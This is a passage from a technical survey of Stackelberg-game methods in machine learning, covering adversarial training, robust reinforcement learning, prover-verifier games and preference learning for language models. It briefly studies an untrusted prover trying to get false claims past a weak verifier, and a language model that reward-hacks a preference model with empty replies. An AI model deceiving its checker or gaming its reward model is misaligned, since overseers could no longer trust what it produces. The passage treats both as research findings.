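During adversarial training, accuracy on perturbed test images often peaks and then falls, even though the classifier keeps improving on perturbed training images. This is called robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues trained the same medium-sized network on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including TRADES and MART, two earlier variants of adversarial training. They tested each network against five kinds of perturbation, once at the point in training where it did best on separate validation images and once at the end. The table gives the lowest of the five accuracies because a classifier is judged against the adversary's most damaging reply.

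| Training method (steps of ascent) | Best point | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD (10) | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES (10) | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART (10) | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA-AT (5) | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA-AT (10) | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA-AT (20) | 45.3% | 45.3% |

The three older methods lose between 2 and 4 points by the end, while BETA-AT loses less than half a point. But a developer who stops training at the best checkpoint gains little from BETA-AT, which with 10 steps is then within a point of PGD and slightly behind MART. Robey and colleagues attribute the absence of overfitting to the new formulation, but it could also come from the extra search. With ten labels, BETA-AT runs nine ascents for every one that PGD runs, and the table doesn't include a PGD follower with nine starts for comparison.

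The margin also worked well for testing. On nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 networks, 30 steps of the margin method gave accuracies within 0.2 points of AutoAttack, a standard suite of four tests that takes much longer. APGD-T, one of the four, came even closer to AutoAttack with the same number of steps. It already targets particular wrong labels, so the result is stronger evidence for aiming at one label at a time than for this particular algorithm. The most robust of the nine networks had an accuracy of 70.7%, compared with 45.8% for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. This difference is far larger than any in the table, though the two networks were tested differently.

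### Followers with aims of their own

Brückner and Scheffer modeled adversarial learning as a Stackelberg game with separate objectives well before this debate, in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011). The learner leads, and whoever produces the future data follows. In their main example, an email provider fixes a spam filter, and a spammer takes the filter into account when writing new messages. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (2012), Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer study the version in which both sides choose simultaneously, and note that the two sides' objectives need not be opposed.

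The right version depends on what the spammer knows. The Stackelberg version assumes the spammer has full knowledge of the filter, which is pessimistic because email providers don't publish all their security measures.

In the two-level game for images, the attacker wants the mistakes that the developer wants to avoid, and the game fails to be zero-sum only because the developer has to train on a surrogate. A spammer's interests, however, are not simply the opposite of the leader's. For example, a spammer could get past a filter by garbling a message until nobody can read it, but would gain nothing. A zero-sum model makes the leader guard against that reply too. This is safe, since no follower can make the leader's loss exceed φ, but the resulting filter may block more legitimate mail than necessary.

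Recent work on strategic classification, where people alter their own data to get a favourable decision, uses the same kind of game. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) represents the follower by a response map, which assigns altered data to every classifier the leader might choose. It gives conditions under which a Stackelberg equilibrium is locally stable, meaning that repeated best responses return to it from nearby. But the proof assumes that the leader's classifier is also the best choice when the follower's altered data stay fixed. The GANs without a Nash equilibrium showed that this is not true at every Stackelberg equilibrium, so the result covers only Stackelberg equilibria that are also Nash equilibria.

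### Including the reply in the leader's update

When the follower's reply is far from optimal or its objective differs from the leader's, the leader's gradient should include the effect of x on the reply. *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (2021) did this for language tasks. Its leader minimises

L(x) + (α/n) Σᵢ ℓᵥ(aᵢ, yᵢᴷ(x), x),

where L is the ordinary training loss, α sets the weight of the adversarial term ℓᵥ, and yᵢᴷ(x) is the perturbation of input i after K steps of an update rule such as projected gradient ascent. K is small because the aim is to do better on ordinary text, not to withstand an attacker, and a strong follower would get in the way.

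After so few steps, yᵢᴷ(x) is generally not a best response, so Danskin's theorem does not justify holding it fixed when differentiating with respect to x. The method differentiates through all K steps, as unrolled GANs do, which adds a gradient term that standard adversarial training leaves out.

*A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) applies the bilevel approach to image classifiers, writing the pixel budget as linear constraints on the follower. In its experiments, three bilevel methods generally did better than standard adversarial training and TRADES. The paper's own method, DS-BLO, had steadier accuracy under attack than one of the other bilevel methods when the amount of added noise varied. In a zero-sum game with exact best responses, the extra term would be zero, so any gains from it must come from inexact responses or differences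 between the two objectives.

Differentiating through the follower's reply requires access to its objective or update rule. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (November 2026) removes this requirement. Its method, LeGo-BiO, treats the follower as an outside program that takes weights and returns a perturbation, and it uses neither the follower's objective nor its derivatives. In the paper's adversarial-training experiment, that program runs PGD with a budget of 10/255. The final test uses a stronger follower, with 50 steps from each of 10 random starts, so a classifier can't score well just by exploiting weaknesses in the routine it trained against.

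## Reinforcement learning and language models

In adversarial training, the follower finds its reply with a few gradient steps on an image. In reinforcement learning, each player is a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that assigns a probability to every possible action in every situation. Training improves a policy by trial and error, making actions that led to high reward more likely. Finding the follower's best response therefore takes a whole training run, and the leader observes only samples of that response, in the episodes the two policies play.

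If the leader's policy stays fixed, the follower has an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Garrido-Merchán points out that this stops being true when both players learn at once, because each one's progress changes the other's environment. Systems that carry the Stackelberg name handle this in different ways, and three checks help to compare them:

- Are the players' payoffs opposed?
- Does training bring the follower close to a best response?
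- Does the leader's update account for the follower's reply?

If the players' payoffs are opposed and the follower plays a best response, it matters little whether the leader's gradient includes the term for the follower's reply, because that term vanishes at a best response. If the payoffs are not opposed, the term matters even when the follower replies perfectly, as in von Stackelberg's model of two firms.

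### An agent and an adversary

An agent trained in a simulator can fail in the real world if friction, delays or the behaviour of other drivers differ from the simulation. One remedy is to train it alongside an adversary that disturbs the simulation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes the agent the leader because its developers fix its policy before it meets any real disturbance.

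They also change the adversary's payoff. In a zero-sum game the adversary does best by making the task impossible, and the agent then has nothing to learn from. Their adversary instead maximises

α · (−agent's return) + (1 − α) · (best possible return),

where the return is the total reward in an episode. The program estimates the best possible return by training a separate "oracle" agent under the same disturbances. With α = 1 the game is zero-sum. With α = 1/2 the adversary maximises the agent's regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible return.

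Suppose the adversary can either block a road or fill it with traffic. If it blocks the road, every driver scores 0. If it adds traffic, the agent scores 2 and the best possible driver scores 10. A zero-sum adversary blocks the road to minimize the agent's score. With α = 1/2, the adversary gets 0 for blocking and 4 for traffic, so it chooses traffic, which is a hard but solvable problem.

In each round the agent steps along the total derivative described earlier, which includes the expected shift in the adversary's policy. The adversary takes only one gradient step, so it may be far from a best response. The program estimates the second derivatives from sampled episodes. It also adds a multiple of the identity matrix, as Fiez and colleagues did for GANs, and a large enough multiple reduces the update to an ordinary policy gradient.

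Huang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car merging onto a highway. Within about 20 rounds, a zero-sum adversary learned to block the main lane, and the agent's reward stayed at its lowest possible value from then on. With α = 1/2, the agent learned to merge, move on to the far lane, and handle a wide range of aggressive driving. The change of payoff probably explains most of the improvement, since a zero-sum adversary would also block the lane if it moved second.

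A second task, landing a spacecraft whose engine commands arrive late, tested the two changes separately. Setting α to 0.4 or 0.5 worked well, while 0 made agents fragile and 0.6 or more made them overcautious. With α fixed at 1/2, the update that accounts for the adversary's reply trained more steadily than GDA, and its results varied much less. It also beat a version in which the adversary took three steps for each of the agent's. Because only the learning rule differed, this is fairly direct evidence for including the reply, though it comes from five runs on one small task. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) likewise attributes more stable training to a policy gradient that takes the attack's response into account.

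### A policy and a world model

Model-based reinforcement learning needs fewer real-world trials because it trains the policy inside a learned world model, a network that predicts the result of each action. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) treats this as a game between a policy player, which maximises the reward that the model predicts, and a model player, which minimises prediction error on the data that the policy collects. The payoffs are not opposed, because accurate predictions usually help the policy.

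They bound how far the policy falls short of the best one in the real environment by a constant times

ε_π + √ε_M/(1 − γ)² + D/(1 − γ).

Here ε_π is the policy's shortfall inside the model, ε_M is the model's error on the policy's data, and γ is the weight of a reward one step later. D measures how wrongly the model predicts where the best policy would go. Training can shrink ε_π and ε_M but not necessarily D. For example, if a robot's model wrongly predicts that a corridor is blocked, the policy avoids the corridor and never collects the data that would correct the model. Neither player can gain by changing alone, even though the robot's route is longer than necessary.

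Either player can lead:

- **Policy as leader.** The program fits the model closely to recent data, and then takes one cautious step on the policy.
- **Model as leader.** The program optimises the policy thoroughly inside the current model, collects data with it, and then updates the model cautiously on all the data so far.

On four simulated robot tasks, training was quick and steady whichever player led, and it was faster when the policy led. GDA was much slower. When both players made large changes at once, training made no consistent progress.

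Rajeswaran and colleagues then changed a simulated arm's task during training. When they altered the length of its forearm, the policy-led version recovered faster, because it fits its model to recent data and soon discards data from the old arm. When they moved the targets instead, the model-led version recovered faster, because its model was accurate over a wider area. The two versions also keep different amounts of old data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the order of play.

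In both versions the follower trains to near a best response, but the leader's update omits the term for how the follower's reply changes with the leader's parameters. Training can therefore settle only where each player's gradient is zero with the other player held fixed. These are the conditions for a Nash equilibrium, and they are the same whichever player leads. The choice of leader therefore affects how training proceeds and which point it reaches, but not the kind of equilibrium. Rajeswaran and colleagues left the full gradient to future work. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the leader's total derivative in a related setting, where the policy has to learn from a fixed dataset.

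### Provers and verifiers

In prover-verifier games, whether the equilibrium is useful depends on the order in which the players commit. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a weak but trusted verifier to answer yes-or-no questions with the help of messages from a stronger, untrusted prover. The verifier's loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The prover's loss is the negative log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whatever the correct answer is. Their interests therefore coincide when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

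The verifier should be complete, meaning some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and sound, meaning no prover can convince it of a false one. The game can be played in eight orders, depending on when each player fixes its strategy and when the players learn the particular question and its answer.

| Order of commitment | Is the equilibrium a reliable proof system? | What can go wrong |
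|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | yes | – |
| Verifier, question, prover | yes | – |
| Both together, then question | sometimes | the verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, verifier, question | no | the prover reveals nothing |
| Any of the four orders in which the verifier commits after the question | no | the verifier just outputs the known answer |

When the verifier leads, it can commit to accepting only messages that it can check. The prover's best reply is then a valid proof when the correct answer is "yes", and no message can convince the verifier of a false "yes". This verifier makes no mistakes, so any equilibrium in which the verifier leads must do equally well.

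A prover that leads does best by being uninformative. Suppose half the answers are yes and the verifier learns only from the message. After message m, its best response is to say "yes" with probability q(m), the share of true "yes" cases among those that produce m. The average of q(m) is 1/2 whatever the prover does. Since −log is convex, the prover's average loss satisfies

E[−log q(m)] ≥ −log E[q(m)] = log 2,

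and a prover reaches this minimum by sending the same message every time.

If the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, a reliable proof system is a Nash equilibrium, but so is an outcome in which the prover is useless and the verifier ignores it. Anil and colleagues nevertheless trained the simultaneous game, because calculating gradients for the sequential one takes a lot of computation. In one task they updated the verifier five times for each prover update, although the usual advice is to update the follower, here the prover, more often.

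They then tested whether the verifier could have acted as the leader. They froze it and either kept training the prover or optimised the messages directly, which brings the follower much closer to a best response. In one task, the verifier could see only part of an image and relied on the prover to tell it where to look. The frozen verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected about 99% or more of the false ones, while a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim. The tasks were tiny, and an optimiser may miss a deceptive message. Even so, testing a finished leader against a newly trained follower is useful however the leader was trained.

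### Learning from preferences

Developers often train language models on human preferences. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model that scores each answer, and the language model learns to produce high-scoring answers. However, a group can prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and scores cannot represent such a cycle.

Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. If the data contain only the first two comparisons, a reward model puts A on top, and if they contain only the last two, it puts B on top. The Nash equilibrium of a game between two answers doesn't depend in this way on which comparisons are collected, but it is random, with A chosen half the time, B 20% of the time and C 30%.

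In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), one policy, the leader, answers first, and a second, the follower, sees that answer and tries to beat it. The follower maximises f, the probability that people prefer its answer, and the leader minimises it. In the example, the follower beats A with C 60% of the time, B with A 65% of the time and C with B 75% of the time, so the leader answers A, which loses least often. Randomising can't help the leader, because the follower sees the answer that was drawn, just as an attacker may see which classifier a developer released.

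The follower's network has a reply to every possible answer, so it is the kind of complete plan that subgame perfection requires. Its best reply to a given answer doesn't depend on how often the leader gives that answer, so the follower's target stays fixed while the leader learns, unlike that of a GAN's discriminator.

The follower can also serve a user whose taste differs from the majority's. If the three groups are equally large, two independent draws from the Nash equilibrium include a given user's favourite 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. One answer from the leader and one revision by the follower include it 67% of the time, and a second revision raises this to 100% because the three answers then cover the whole cycle.

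The training algorithm, StackelbergGDA, is a form of gradient descent-ascent (GDA) in which the follower learns faster than the leader. For language models, a single network plays both roles with different prompts, and the loss gives more weight to the follower's part. The algorithm credits each of the leader's answers by how well it does after the follower replies, so the leader's update accounts for the current follower without second derivatives. The guarantee covers only the average of the policies over training, and it requires that the algorithm be able to adjust every probability separately.

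Pásztor and colleagues compared StackelbergGDA with Nash-MD-PG, which aims for the Nash equilibrium, on small Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the share of comparisons in which their preference model favoured StackelbergGDA.

| Parameters | Leader's answer | Follower's revision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 51.1% |
| 3 billion | 36.2% | 49.3% |

At the two larger sizes the leader clearly loses, and even the revision, which takes a second round of generation, only matches a single answer from the rival. Pásztor and colleagues note that the largest leader was still improving when training stopped. The follower's results are more convincing. At the smallest size, people were estimated to prefer its revision over Nash-MD-PG's original answer 60% of the time, although it had never trained on that model's answers. Nash-MD-PG did not improve its own answers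 when asked to revise them.

Giving the follower less weight raised the 1.5-billion-parameter leader's win rate over the untrained model from 72% to 85%. But the leader had learned to answer every prompt with a short, empty request for more information. These responses exploited a weakness in the preference model, and changing the order of play between two policies cannot fix that weakness.

### Searching for errors in the preference model

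In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (October 2026), Formenti, Agrawal and Garg use a Stackelberg game to look for pairs of answers that a preference model ranks the wrong way round, so that people can label those pairs. They can't ask people about every new pair during training, so they train five preference models on separate data and measure how much the five disagree.

The leader answers a prompt, and the follower sees the answer and writes another. The leader minimises and the follower maximises the payoff u(a, b), which is the variance of the five models' predictions for the leader's answer a and the follower's answer b. If the follower copies the leader's answer, all five models predict exactly 50%, so the variance is zero. Copying would instead maximise a payoff based on how close the average prediction is to 50%, although that measure was a slightly better guide to errors than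 variance.

Both players also incur a penalty for moving away from their starting policies, x₀ and y₀. The penalty is a weight, τ_L or τ_F, times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. For a single prompt, the unique equilibrium is

y\*(b | a) ∝ y₀(b | a) exp(u(a, b)/τ_F)

x\*(a) ∝ x₀(a) exp(−V(a)/τ_L),

where V(a) = τ_F log Σ_b y₀(b | a) exp(u(a, b)/τ_F). V is a softened version of the worst-case function, and it approaches the maximum of u(a, b) over b as τ_F shrinks to zero. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, because y\* is the best reply to every answer a.

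The algorithm, Stackelberg Mirror Descent-Ascent (SMIDA), approaches this equilibrium step by step. The follower's update is

y_{t+1} ∝ y_t^{1−s} · y₀^s · exp(ηu), with s = ητ_F,

where η is its step size. The leader's update has the same form, but it lowers the probability of answers that do badly against the current follower. The leader underestimates the cost of each answer by exactly τ_F times the KL divergence of y_t from y\*, so its estimates improve as the follower learns. If the follower's s is at most 1 and larger than the leader's, the bound on each player's error shrinks by a factor of 1 − s per step, with that player's own s. With s = 1 the follower reaches its best response in one step.

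This guarantee covers the final policies, not just their average. It also applies to the preference game of Pásztor and colleagues, who had left that question open. But it assumes a table with an entry for every prompt and pair of answers, which is impossible for a language model. The neural version, DEEP-SMIDA, uses two networks of 1.5 billion parameters. In each step it draws four answers to each prompt and four replies to each answer, then scores each answer by the average result of its replies. The follower's learning rate starts equal to the leader's and rises to 2.5 times as large during a warm-up, because training was often unstable without this. Nothing shows how close the follower comes to a best response.

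The experiments used another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in place of human judges. Disagreement predicted errors moderately well. The five models' average prediction matched the judge on 92% of pairs in the tenth with the least disagreement and 59% in the tenth with the most. The next table compares the trained players with the untrained ones on new prompts. "High disagreement" means above the 90th percentile for the untrained players' pairs.

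| Share of all generated pairs | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| High disagreement and ranked wrongly | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Ranked wrongly | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubles the number of errors that the disagreement test catches per pair generated. But people would label only the high-disagreement pairs, and training lowers the share of those that are errors from roughly 44% to about 30%. The game therefore saves computation more than it saves human labelling, unless the errors it finds are more valuable. They might be, since a policy under training could exploit them, but the paper doesn't test whether correcting them improves the preference model.

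Training the leader improved the follower's results. On a standard test, a follower trained against a fixed leader satisfied all the instructions in 28% of the prompts, compared with 35% for one whose leader was also learning. The judge preferred the leader's answers to those of a Nash-trained model 55% of the time, although the leader had trained only to avoid disagreement.

### Looser uses of the name

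In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the leader is a bandit algorithm rather than a language model. It learns only from the results of the options it tries, and it chooses which instructions a pool of language models will practise on. Two models answer each instruction, the others judge the answers, and the models then train on the judgments. The leader's reward is highest for instructions that are hard but answerable and that separate the two answers by a suitable margin.

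The leader moves first in each round, but little else in the method is specific to a Stackelberg game. The leader is rewarded for informative contests and the models for good answers, so their payoffs aren't opposed. The models train one round at a time, and the bandit raises the probability of instructions that recently produced high rewards without predicting how the models will change. Hahn and colleagues describe the outcome at convergence as a Stackelberg equilibrium in which neither side can improve given the other's behaviour, but that is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The method beat the strongest rival training method by up to 7.4% across three pools of models and 12 benchmarks, which is evidence for adapting the choice of instructions during training, whether or not the game is Stackelberg.

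| System | Payoffs opposed? | Follower close to a best response? | Leader's update accounts for the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | only if α = 1 | no, one step per round | yes, with second derivatives |
| Rajeswaran and colleagues, either order | no | approximately | no |
| Anil and colleagues | only when the answer is no | only in the test after training | no |
| Pásztor and colleagues | yes | unknown for language models | yes, through sampled replies |
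| *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* | yes | proved for tables, unknown for language models | yes, through sampled replies |
| Hahn and colleagues | no | no | no |
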